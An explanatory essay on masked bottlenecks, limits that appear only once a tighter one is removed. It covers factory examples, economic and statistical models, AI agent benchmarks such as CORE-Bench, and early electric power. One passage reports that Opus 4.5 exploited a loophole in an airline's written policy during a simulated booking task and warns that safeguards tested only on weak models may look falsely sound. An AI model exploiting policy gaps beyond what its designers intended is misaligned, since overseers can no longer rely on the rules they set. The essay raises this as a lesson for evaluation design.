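# Masked bottlenecks: limits that appear only after an earlier limit is removed

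## What a masked bottleneck is

A masked bottleneck is a limit that already exists in a system but has little or no visible effect until someone removes an earlier, tighter one. Factory managers run into one when a faster machine raises output by less than they paid for. In AI systems, builders and testers find one when a stronger model, or better software around the same model, exposes a fault elsewhere that nobody had recorded.

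Suppose every bag a workshop makes must be cut, sewn and packed. The cutters can handle 40 bags an hour, the sewers 60 and the packers 55, so the workshop ships 40 an hour. The owner then buys a cutting machine that can handle 100. Cutting capacity rises by 60 bags an hour, but output rises by only 15, to 55, because the packers can't handle any more. Output is the minimum of the three capacities: min(40, 60, 55) = 40 before the purchase and min(100, 60, 55) = 55 after it.

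The owner could not have found this limit in her own records. In all the months before the purchase, the packers never received more than 40 bags in an hour, and they packed every one. The log would have been the same whether they could pack 41 bags an hour or 4,000, so it shows only that they can pack at least 40. Statisticians call such data censored. Collecting more of it would not help, because even a year of records at 40 bags an hour would not put an upper limit on the packers' capacity. The packers' idle time, about sixteen minutes of every hour, is a faint clue. The owner could time them on a few bags and work out that they should manage about 55 an hour, provided they keep up that pace without the breaks.

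The binding constraint is the limit that currently sets the system's output, so relaxing it raises output. In the example, cutting is the binding constraint at first. Slack is the unused capacity of any other part, here 20 bags an hour in sewing and 15 in packing. Adding capacity to either would have gained the owner nothing, so economists say the extra capacity has a "shadow price" of zero. The masked bottleneck is the packers' limit of 55. The sewers' limit of 60 would bind next if the owner hired more packers.

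How much stays hidden depends on where the tightest limit is. Cutting comes first, so slow cutting leaves every later step short of work. If the packers had been the slowest, half-finished stock would have piled up in front of them while the cutters and sewers worked at full speed, where the owner could see their limits, unless the owner had slowed everyone to the packers' pace. The largest pile can also form in front of a step that isn't limiting output. If the new machine runs at full speed, 100 cut bags an hour reach the sewers, who finish 60, and those 60 reach the packers, who finish 55. The pile in front of the sewers grows by 40 an hour and the pile in front of the packers by only 5, yet hiring more sewers would leave output at 55.

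Several fields have their own version of the idea. In manufacturing it belongs to the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt introduced in the 1980s. Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* describes the theory as finding the most important limiting factor and improving it until it no longer limits. *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)* gives Goldratt's five steps in their original wording. The manager identifies the constraint, decides how to exploit it (get the most out of it as it stands), subordinates everything else to that decision, elevates the constraint (adds capacity), and returns to the first step if the constraint has been broken. The last step presupposes another constraint, but the manager looks for it only after the old one has gone. Historians of technology have a related term, Thomas Hughes's "reverse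 salient", for the lagging component that holds back a whole technological system.

Reliability engineers deal more with faults than with capacity. Electropedia's *fault masking* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as a "condition in which one fault prevents the detection of another" and adds that it may conceal a progressive loss of redundancy. In the workshop, the packers' capacity could fall from 55 bags an hour to 45 over a couple of years, and nobody would notice as long as only 40 arrived each hour.

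### Known, masked and created limits

When people talk about "the next bottleneck" they may mean any of three things, and each calls for different preparation.

Sometimes everyone knows about a limit before it binds. *The Shape of AI*, an essay in One Useful Thing, a newsletter on AI and work, gives drug development as an example. Suppose AI produces ten times as many good drug candidates. Doctors would still have to recruit, dose and monitor human patients in clinical trials, and the American regulator would still require people to review each application, so approval would limit how quickly new drugs reach the market. People can foresee this by reading the trial schedules and regulations. The workshop owner would be in the same position if the packers had told her their top speed. Preparing for a known limit may still be expensive.

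In the masked case the limit is just as real, and nobody has found it. That was the owner's actual position.

A created bottleneck is a new limit caused by the fix itself. Suppose the new cutting machine is so large that the owner has to remove a packing table to make room for it, which slows the packers from 55 bags an hour to 48.

Masked and created bottlenecks look alike afterwards, because in both cases the owner made an improvement and then trouble appeared in packing. The difference is whether packing would have failed under the same load before the fix. She could have tested this with the old cutters still in place, by setting aside finished bags for a few days and then sending the packers 60 in one hour. Suppose they had managed 55. Packing now falls 12 bags an hour short of what the sewers deliver, and both kinds of bottleneck would contribute to the shortfall, with 5 bags coming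 from a limit that was there all along and 7 from the missing table.

The distinction determines what an early search could have found. Stressing the old line would have exposed the limit of 55 but not the missing table, because the table was still there. Only a trial of the new arrangement or a look at the floor plan could have revealed that problem.

The test is less decisive when a fix changes the work itself. If the new machine left loose threads that jammed the packing equipment, the equipment could always have jammed on loose threads, but it hadn't received any before. Whether this limit was masked or created depends on whether "the same load" includes the threads. The owner would want to know whether anyone had reason to test the old line with loose threads.

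### Agents, scaffolds, benchmarks and elicitation

Most of the AI evidence concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, where it runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next step until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

A model cannot do this alone. It needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that passes it the tools, instructions and memory and carries out the commands it writes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Like the workshop's output, an agent's score is therefore a single number that depends on several parts and doesn't show which one limited it.

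A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that lets people compare systems. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 tasks in AI research and development, contributed by about 60 researchers. Each task comes with a working baseline and has a best possible score. An agent's result is the share of the gap between the two that it closes on a hidden test. Where the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 available points, or 71%. The best of the 13 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap across all the tasks.

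Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, more computation or further training. The number of attempts also affects the result. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, which is the relevant figure for judging whether it is reliable. By the same arithmetic, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, which is the relevant figure for judging whether it can do the task at all.

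### Strengths behind weak tools, faults behind weak models

A weak part can hide another part's strengths as well as its limits. Slow cutters, for example, hid the packers' capacity to pack another 15 bags an hour. A clear AI example is CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard for the benchmark's hardest level, the agent receives only a paper's code. It must install the software the code depends on, run the code, and read the output and figures to answer questions, in that order. An agent that gets stuck on installation never reaches the figures, so its score doesn't show how well it would have read them.

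In late 2025 the team that runs the leaderboard reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, a scaffold from Anthropic, and it scored 78%. After the team corrected faults in the grading, the figure was 95%. The model itself had not changed. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account of the episode, also compares the two scaffolds on three older models, before any correction to the grading:

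| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Judged by the standard scaffold alone, Opus 4.5 would have seemed worse at this work than Opus 4.1. Yet Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad tool. The team is unsure what explains the pattern. One guess is that Anthropic tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. The poor fit with CORE-Agent would then have arrived with the new models, which is closer to a created bottleneck. The other guess is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The instructions would then be a masked limit that affects only strong models. Tuning of the 4.5 series cannot fully explain the pattern, because Sonnet 4 also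 gained 14 points from the switch to Claude Code. The leaderboard lists only one run for each of these results, so the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance.

The grading faults are easier to classify. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%. To decide which answers to accept, the team had run each task three times by hand and allowed for the variation between runs. Where the three runs agreed exactly, the grader allowed no variation and rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that lost credit for answering 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. Other answers failed because the agent had used a valid method that the designers had not foreseen. The grader had the rounding fault before stronger agents came along and would have rejected 96.12 on the first day, but weak agents seldom got far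 enough to submit it.

Another task failed because a dataset had disappeared from the web since the team built the benchmark. That fault was new, and no improvement to the agent caused it. Parts can decay while not under load, as Electropedia's entry notes.

Software teams routinely check for created faults with regression tests, which rerun tasks that the system used to pass. Anthropic's guide recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% on these tests, so that a drop signals that a change has broken something. Repeated trials can rule out an unlucky run. Regression tests do little to catch masked faults, because the old system never reached the tasks that would expose them. They also miss created faults on tasks that nobody thought to include. The guide warns that a team which tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.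 That could include questions the earlier version might have answered from memory, such as who founded Apple.

Weak models can also make a poor safeguard look good. If no agent has yet found a way around a rule or filter meant to prevent harmful actions, its clean record, like the packers' log, is evidence only that it withstands weak attempts. CORE-Bench is only a partial parallel, since its grader rejected good work, whereas the worry about a safeguard is that it lets bad behaviour through. A closer case in Anthropic's guide is a simulated airline-booking task, in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's written policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The loophole was already in the policy, but an airline that had tested it only on models too weak to spot the gap could reasonably have concluded that the policy was sound.

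Forecasters and safety planners both depend on estimates of this kind. METR (2026), a group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, uses forecasts of AI capabilities as one input to its assessments, so a mistake about hidden limits can pass from the forecast into the safety plan. Forecasters expect too much from the next improvement if they miss a later weakness, and too little if they miss a hidden strength. A safeguard's weakness may not show until a model becomes able to exploit it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss what might slow AI down and whether anyone will anticipate it. They consider the idea that agents have to work under real conditions before they encounter the failures they can learn from.

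Can anyone find masked bottlenecks while the earlier limit is still in place? If people often cannot, how should forecasters predict progress, and what should safety planners have ready before that limit is removed?

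## What formal models say about seeing the next limit in advance

How much an early search can find depends on how a system's parts combine. In the workshop, output equals the capacity of the slowest step, so a small improvement to any other step doesn't change output. In other systems, such an improvement still has part of its effect. Economists and computer designers have models for several of these cases, and statisticians have a theorem about what nobody can learn from records of failure alone.

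### Output as a minimum

Justus von Liebig, a nineteenth-century German chemist, popularised the rule that the scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth. If a field is short of phosphorus, adding nitrogen won't produce more wheat. Economists use the same form for production in fixed proportions, where output is Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …). Each x is the available amount of an input, and each a is the amount of that input needed per unit of output. *A Bottleneck Principle for Techno-Metabolic Chains* (2017) derives the workshop's rule for a chain of production steps running at a steady rate. Stock builds up in front of the slowest step, so the steps before it don't affect the chain's output.

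Most factories make several products, so more than one limit can bind at a time. *Duality*, a chapter of Stanford course notes by Van Roy and Mason, gives the example of a factory that makes cars and trucks. Every thousand cars earns $3 million and uses 4.44% of the capacity for car assembly, 4% for metal stamping and 3% for engine assembly. Every thousand trucks earns $2.5 million and uses 6.67% of the capacity for truck assembly, 2.86% for stamping and 6% for engine assembly. The most profitable plan is to make about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, which earns $77.3 million. It runs stamping and engine assembly at full capacity, car assembly at about 90% and truck assembly at about 43%.

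The shadow price of a department is the rate at which profit rises as its capacity grows. An extra 1% of stamping capacity is worth $0.681 million here, and an extra 1% of engine capacity $0.092 million. Extra capacity in car or truck assembly is worth nothing. This is an example of a general rule called complementary slackness, which McCarl and Spreen (2020) explain in economic terms in *Duality in Linear Programming*. If the best plan leaves some of a resource unused, the shadow price of that resource is zero. In symbols, uᵢ × (bᵢ − usedᵢ) = 0 for every resource i, where uᵢ is the shadow price and bᵢ the amount available.

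An experiment that adds 1% to truck assembly will therefore show no detectable effect. Like the packers' log, it does not show the manager how much spare capacity there is.

Shadow prices also hold only while the same limits bind. Van Roy and Mason show on a diagram that a large enough increase in engine capacity makes truck assembly the new limit. Their figures imply that this happens when engine capacity has risen by about 33%, and the engine price of $0.092 million per 1% of capacity holds until then. The stamping price is over seven times as high, but it holds only until stamping capacity has risen by 5.5%, when car assembly is full. A manager who bought 20% more stamping capacity and multiplied by the shadow price would expect an extra $13.6 million but get $3.8 million.

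She could have avoided the mistake by calculating the next limit from the table of capacities, which has all the data needed. Car assembly is a masked bottleneck only for someone who has to judge from profits and small experiments. Stamping's high shadow price doesn't help that person, because the size of a shadow price doesn't show how much capacity can be added before it changes.

Removing capacity can be more informative than adding it. Suppose the manager closes truck assembly lines one at a time. Profit starts to fall only after she has closed about 57% of them, so she learns that the full department could handle a little over twice its present load. She has found a masked limit without changing the binding constraints. The inference holds only if the closed lines are as good as the open ones and the full department would handle twice the work as well as half of it handles the present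 load.

Testing one improvement at a time can also mislead when two limits take effect at the same point. In an example from McCarl and Spreen, a firm earns 3 per unit of one product and 2 per unit of another. It can make at most 50 of each and at most 100 in total, so it makes 50 of each and earns 250. Raising the total limit to 101 gains nothing, because both products are already at their own limits. Raising the limit on the lower-earning product to 51 also gains nothing, because the firm is already making 100 units. Raising both limits together gains 2. An engineer who tested each change separately would see no gain from either and might drop both. Testing a decrease would have revealed that the total limit matters, because lowering it to 99 reduces earnings by 2.

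### Output as a product of success rates

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which a mistake at any one task can ruin the result. The name refers to the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker's quality, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task, and expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If each task either succeeds or ruins everything, multiplying the q values gives the probability that the whole job succeeds.

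If a job has three steps that succeed 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 4.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9). Perfecting step two raises this to 9%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Perfecting step one first raises success to 45%, and perfecting step two then raises it to 90%, a gain of 45 points. Kremer derives this as a positive cross derivative, meaning that a better worker at one task adds more to output when the workers at the other tasks are good. He uses it to explain why firms tend to hire people of similar skill.

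The masking is weaker than in the car factory. Perfecting step two doubles the success rate whether or not step one is perfect, so a tester who compared ratios and had unlimited runs would see step two's full importance from the start. But runs cost money. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 4.5% to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 490 runs with each version of step two. Once step one is perfect, about 16 runs with each version are enough.

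She could instead score each step separately. Of 100 runs, about 10 get past step one and reach step two. If 5 of those 10 succeed, her estimate for step two is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%, which is so wide that she can hardly tell a poor step from a good one. Only 5 runs reach step three, and even if all 5 succeed there, the interval for that step extends down to 48%. If step one were perfect, all 100 runs would reach step two, and 50 successes would give an interval from about 40% to 60%. With step one as it is, she would need about 1,000 runs to get the same precision for step two.

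This shortage comes from doing the steps in sequence. In Kremer's main model the tasks happen side by side, so an inspector can examine the brakes even on a car whose engine doesn't start, and all 100 cars provide evidence about brakes. Kremer also describes production in stages, where workers save effort by stopping work on an item once they see it is ruined. In his example, Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if his assistant's figure was acceptable. When work stops early, nobody finds out how the later stages would have gone.

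More runs will not correct the estimate for a later step if the tasks that reach it are unusual. Suppose that 10 tasks in every 100 are easy and that step one succeeds only on those. Step two works on 5 of the 10 easy tasks but would work on only 10 of the 90 hard ones. The tester records a 50% success rate at step two, and would record about the same rate after a million runs. Once step one works on every task, step two succeeds on 15 tasks in 100. If step three still works 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 13.5% of the time, not the 45% forecast by multiplying the old rates for steps two and three. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent. Multiplying the rates requires the same assumption, which fails when the same source of difficulty affects more than one step.

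Small improvements spread over many steps can also add up to a sudden change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs as sequences of steps, in which firms can hand unbroken runs of steps, called chains, to AI. In this model, productivity rises non-linearly as AI improves. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can produce a similar pattern on its own. If ten independent steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%.

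### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies when the parts of a job run one after another. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, disputed the idea that many processors working in parallel would soon replace faster single ones. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which seemed to require doing things in sequence. He thought a dedicated system might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Parallel processing could then make a computer at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors it had.

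Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but its argument is usually written as a formula. If a share s of the original time becomes k times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k). Suppose a job takes 100 hours and somebody makes 80 hours of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 0.8, so the job now takes 20.8 hours. It is 4.8 times as fast, and the unchanged 20 hours make up 96% of the new total. Even if the 80 hours had shrunk to zero, the job would be only 5 times as fast.

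Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a big improvement cuts that to about 21 by speeding up everything except one 20-hour part. This next limit is easy to see in advance by timing each part of the job. Doubling the speed of the 20-hour part saves 10 hours whether it is done before or after the big improvement. But those 10 hours are only 10% of the original total, compared with 48% of the reduced one, so a person who ranks projects by percentage gain may overlook this one at first.

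The measurements have to cover every step, though, and the timings have to stay the same after the change. *Amdahl's law*, an encyclopedia text, notes that the analysis leaves out other possible bottlenecks, such as the rate at which memory can supply data. Suppose the improved part of the job needs data 100 times as fast as before, but memory can supply it only 10 times as fast. The 80 hours then shrink to 8, and the job becomes 3.6 times as fast instead of the 4.8 times the formula predicted. Memory had added no time on the old machine because it supplied data faster than the processor needed it. It was a masked bottleneck of the minimum kind inside a job that otherwise followed Amdahl's law.

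Amdahl's paper also has an example of a created bottleneck. He estimated that two processors sharing one memory would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance of one, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at the same moment. Timing a single processor would not have shown this loss, because no other processor would have been using the memory. Amdahl could estimate the loss because he knew how the combined machine would work.

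People may also change the job once they have a faster machine. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, with sequential work taking 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. For a job of fixed size with that much sequential work, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. The Sandia researchers had enlarged their problems to suit the machine. They simulated stresses, waves and fluids in finer detail, which added parallel work and hardly any sequential work. The formula was still correct for a fixed job, but a forecaster who used it to predict the next limit would also have needed to predict what the researchers would do with the extra computing power.

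### Elasticity, from full masking to none

Economists can treat these models as points on one scale. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of another. In practice they look at how far firms change the mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. With two inputs A and B and a constant elasticity, output is

Y = (γAʳ + (1 − γ)Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

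and γ is the weight on A. As σ approaches zero, this becomes the minimum. At σ = 1/2 it is a harmonic mean, the average that applies when times add up, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it is a geometric mean, which multiplies the inputs as Kremer's model does. When σ is infinite, output is a weighted sum, and either input can fully replace the other.

The table shows the gain from doubling B from 4 to 8, with equal weights, first when A is scarce at 1 unit and then after A is raised to 16.

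| Elasticity | Gain from doubling B while A is scarce | Gain from doubling B after A is raised |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (minimum) | 0% | 100% |
| 1/2 (harmonic mean) | 11% | 67% |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 41% | 41% |
| Infinite (sum) | 80% | 20% |

When the elasticity is below 1, relaxing one limit makes the other more important, and the effect grows as the elasticity falls. Above 1, B matters less once A is plentiful. Masking is complete only at an elasticity of zero. At 1/2, a careful experiment on B would find an 11% effect, though its designers might well underrate B. Even an unlimited supply of B would raise output by only 25% while A stayed at 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the same point about whole economies in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* When the elasticity between tasks is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, and they call the tasks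 "weak links".

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) combines scores for several possible bottlenecks using a low elasticity, 1/6, instead of simply taking the lowest score. The weakest score still dominates, but the result doesn't depend entirely on a single score that might be mismeasured.

Masking can be complete in the long run even when the elasticity between tasks is intermediate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of 0.61 between them. AI progress raises both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. The return to efficiency is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return to capability is the number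 of times the ceiling imposed by the remaining human-only tasks doubles from the same doubling of effort. With computing power and staff held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the smaller return is above 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. A higher return to capability could speed up research for a while, but it wouldn't affect whether progress accelerates in the long run, so in that sense its shadow price is zero. The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power needed for training and experiments. Tadepalli warns that the model can't show whether a shortage of computing power for either would prevent an explosion. The return to efficiency is therefore the next limit only among those in the model.

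These models help with prediction only if the elasticity of substitution is known, and past data often don't determine it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it for computing power and human labour in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which would make it easy to replace one input with the other. When they instead measured how many experiments that computing power could support at close to the size of a firm's largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the pure minimum.

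The gap arises because raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The data are also thin. The same 27 observations fit both estimates, and for lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm's research computing was always a third of its training computing, a ratio that comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. With a fixed supply of computing power, adding more AI researchers would stop helping almost at once if the lower estimate is right, but there would be no cap on what an ever larger number of them could achieve if the higher one is right.

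Better records of the same kind might not settle the question. In an appendix to *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) discuss a proof by Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden that smooth data over time cannot separate the elasticity between capital and labour from a tendency of new technology to favour one input. If firms use more machines per worker as wages rise, they may find it easy to substitute machines for workers, or the latest inventions may have favoured machines. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a change in prices unrelated to technology. One study that Grossman and Oberfield describe used shifts in the supply of workers caused by changes in how pleasant a place was to live in, and found long-run elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5 in manufacturing plants.

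### Competing risks

Medical statisticians met the problem of hidden limits when they tried to work out how long people would live if doctors could eliminate one cause of death. Their data came from people who were still exposed to every cause, and when somebody dies of heart disease at 60, there is no record of when cancer would have killed them. Engineers have the same difficulty with a machine that can break in two ways. Bedford and Meilijson use this case to introduce the problem in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*. The machine's observed life is min(T₁, T₂), where each T is the time at which one kind of failure would occur if the other didn't happen first. This formula is the same as the workshop's, except that it measures time instead of bags.

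Suppose a laundry has 100 washing machines. In the first year, 50 stop with broken belts, and in the second year the other 50 stop with burnt-out motors. The manufacturer now offers an unbreakable belt, and the owner wants to know how many machines would last through the first year with it.

If every motor was good for more than a year, all 100 machines would get through. But if the 50 machines with broken belts were the ones that staff kept overloading, and their motors were within weeks of burning out, only 50 would get through. The laundry's records would be the same in both cases, and records from another 10,000 machines that failed in the same pattern wouldn't help tell the cases apart.

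Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of the times and causes of failure cannot show whether the causes are independent. Even with so many records that chance plays no part, there is always a set of independent failure times that would produce exactly those records. Unless the analyst assumes something about how the causes are connected, many different predictions of what would happen if one cause were removed fit the records equally well. Tsiatis warned researchers who assume independence that a good fit is no evidence for it, because a model with independent causes can always be made to fit.

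Assuming independence can produce large errors. Tsiatis gives an example in which the true chance of surviving to age t, if only the first cause of death operated, is e^(−0.1t). An analyst who assumes independence but makes no other mistake gets e^(−0.1t − 0.01t²). At age 5, in the example's arbitrary units, the true chance is 61% and the calculated chance is 47%. At age 10, they are 37% and 14%. This analyst underestimates the benefit of removing the second cause, whereas the tester in the example of the easy and hard tasks overestimated the benefit of perfecting step one. An analyst who doesn't know how the causes are connected can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

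The records do put some bounds on the answer. Between 50 and 100 of the washing machines would get through the first year, whatever the state of the motors. In the three-step job, 5 tasks in 100 pass step two, 5 fail it and 90 never reach it. If step one were perfect, step two would succeed on between 5% and 95% of tasks. Running the job more times would reduce random error but would not narrow that range. The range is wide because step one fails so often, so the tightest bottlenecks leave the most uncertainty about the limits behind them.

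The owner needs another kind of information to narrow the range. She could fit unbreakable belts to ten machines chosen at random and wait to see how long their motors last. The random choice would protect her against picking machines that staff had treated gently. She could also open some of the machines with broken belts and measure the wear on their motors. For this, she would need mechanistic knowledge of how wear leads to burnout, but she wouldn't have to wait for any motors to fail.

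Records of how staff treated each machine may also help. If overloading is the only thing that connects belt and motor failures, she can compare machines with similar loads and treat the two kinds of failure as independent within each group. This assumption is more plausible than the one it replaces, but it could still be wrong, because something she didn't record, such as damp, could affect both parts. Statistical Horizons' *For causal analysis of competing risks* gives a medical example in which heart disease and cancer may share risk factors that a study has left out, and researchers can't test for this in the data.

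Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which measured differences of this sort get round Tsiatis's result entirely. Roughly, if some machines have tougher belts for reasons unrelated to their motors, the owner can compare motor failures across machines with increasingly tough belts and extend the pattern to a belt that never breaks. The conditions apply to two standard families of models, one in which the measured differences multiply the risk of failure and one in which they stretch the time to failure. If the true relationship has some other form, this method is not guaranteed to work.

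### What makes a hidden limit predictable

The manager of the car factory can predict her next limit because she has a complete list of departments, knows each one's capacity from something other than total output, and can assume that a department works the same way at a higher load. Amdahl's law meets similar conditions when the timings cover the whole job. If the list is incomplete, as it was for memory, the calculation gives a wrong answer that looks certain. The same can happen when the parts are used differently, as in Sandia's larger simulations.

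A limit is unidentifiable when different hidden facts would produce the same observations. Total output alone does not determine the capacity of a slack part, and a history of prices and quantities may not determine the elasticity. Records of first failures do not show how the next part would handle the cases that never reached it. In all these situations, more of the same data makes the estimates look more precise without making them more accurate. The ten runs that reached step two are a milder problem, because the tester needs only more runs if success at step one is unrelated to difficulty at step two.

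In testing AI agents, the main uncertainty is often whether that condition holds. Suppose a tester wants to predict how well an agent will read figures on CORE-Bench once it can reliably install the papers' software. She can measure its success rate on the papers whose software it already managed to install. To apply that rate to the rest, she has to assume that papers with hard-to-install software don't also have harder-to-read figures. She can't confirm this from the scores, but she could test it by installing the software herself for a random selection of papers and then having the agent do the remaining work.

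## Case histories from other technologies

In many older technologies, people removed one limit and soon met another. Historical records can help us find out whether anyone described the second limit before the first was removed and, if nobody did, whether a measurement available at the time could have revealed it.

### Reverse salients and what draws inventors' attention

In *Networks of power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes traced the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1930. He called the lagging parts of a growing technology "reverse salients", after the stretches of an advancing army's front that fall behind. Ethan Mollick has since applied the term to AI. In *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, an essay in the magazine Invention & Technology, Hughes writes that inventors make progress by finding the "critical problems" that cause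 the lag, and that solving them lets the system grow or work more efficiently.

Unlike a reverse salient, a masked bottleneck isn't holding the system back yet. *Reading :: Networks of Power* (Spinuzzi, 2004) quotes a passage from Hughes's book in which he says that reverse salients usually come from accidents and coincidences that managers "do not foresee", or foresee but cannot counter quickly. These two cases are very different for anyone planning ahead.

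Some reverse salients come from the improvements themselves. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives the example of the ship's compass. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both changes disturbed the magnetic compass. In this report's terms, that was a created bottleneck. Better guns then made compass errors more serious, because a one-degree error puts a shot about 17 yards off target at 1,000 yards and 175 yards off at 10,000. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and others had introduced the gyrocompass, which doesn't depend on magnetism.

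Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, asked why inventors work on some problems and neglect others. He argued that imbalances between connected parts lead them to particular problems. The desire for profit doesn't explain the choice, because a firm gains from cutting any cost. But most managers need results soon and have to work with the plant they already own, so they work on whatever seems to be the tightest constraint.

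One of his examples is high-speed steel, which Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited in Paris in 1900. Their lathe took heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing lathes could not run that fast or withstand the strain, so over the next decade manufacturers redesigned the frames, gears and controls. The old frames had always been too weak for such cuts, but this had not mattered because the old cutting tools softened first. An engineer could have loaded a frame with weights to see when it bent, but a firm whose tools were wearing out had no reason to pay for that test.

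If Rosenberg is right, people will do little work on a masked bottleneck, because a part with slack causes no trouble. The exceptions are people who think about the whole system. Rosenberg borrows the example of a hi-fi from other economists. Anyone building one can see that a good amplifier is wasted on a poor loudspeaker.

### Electric power

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current, which always flows the same way, at 110 volts. According to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, the price of copper made it uneconomic to send this current more than a mile. For a given amount of power and percentage loss, the copper a line needs rises with the square of the distance and falls with the square of the voltage, so sending the same power twice as far at 110 volts takes four times as much copper. Edison's three-wire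 system extended the range, but only to about six miles.

The short range of direct current didn't matter much while stations were small pilot projects. It became the binding constraint once customers farther away wanted electric light and companies needed larger areas to make a profit. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, removed this limit. A transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer, and at ten times the voltage the line needs only a hundredth of the copper. George Westinghouse's company made its first installation in Buffalo in 1886.

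Lamps worked on either direct or alternating current, but alternating current had no good motor. Nikola Tesla presented one in *A New System of Alternate Current Motors and Transformers*, a lecture to American electrical engineers on 16 May 1888. He said that transformers had left comparatively little to do in distribution, but that the transmission of power for motors still relied almost entirely on direct current. Westinghouse licensed Tesla's patents that year, according to *Westinghouse Induction Motor, 1888-1889*, The Henry Ford museum's description of an early example.

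This limit was never hidden from specialists. Hughes's essay in Invention & Technology recounts that knowledgeable inventors in the mid-1880s knew well that alternating current needed a motor. Five of them, in the United States, Germany and Sweden, patented suitable motors and generators at almost the same time. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his book, describes such simultaneous solutions as common when many people concentrate on a known obstacle.

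The next two limits were harder to see. American alternating-current circuits ran at a high frequency, about 133 cycles a second for Westinghouse's, which was fine for lamps. Tesla's motor worked better at about 60. The circuits had powered lamps well for years without revealing this problem, and nobody could test a practical motor on them before one existed.

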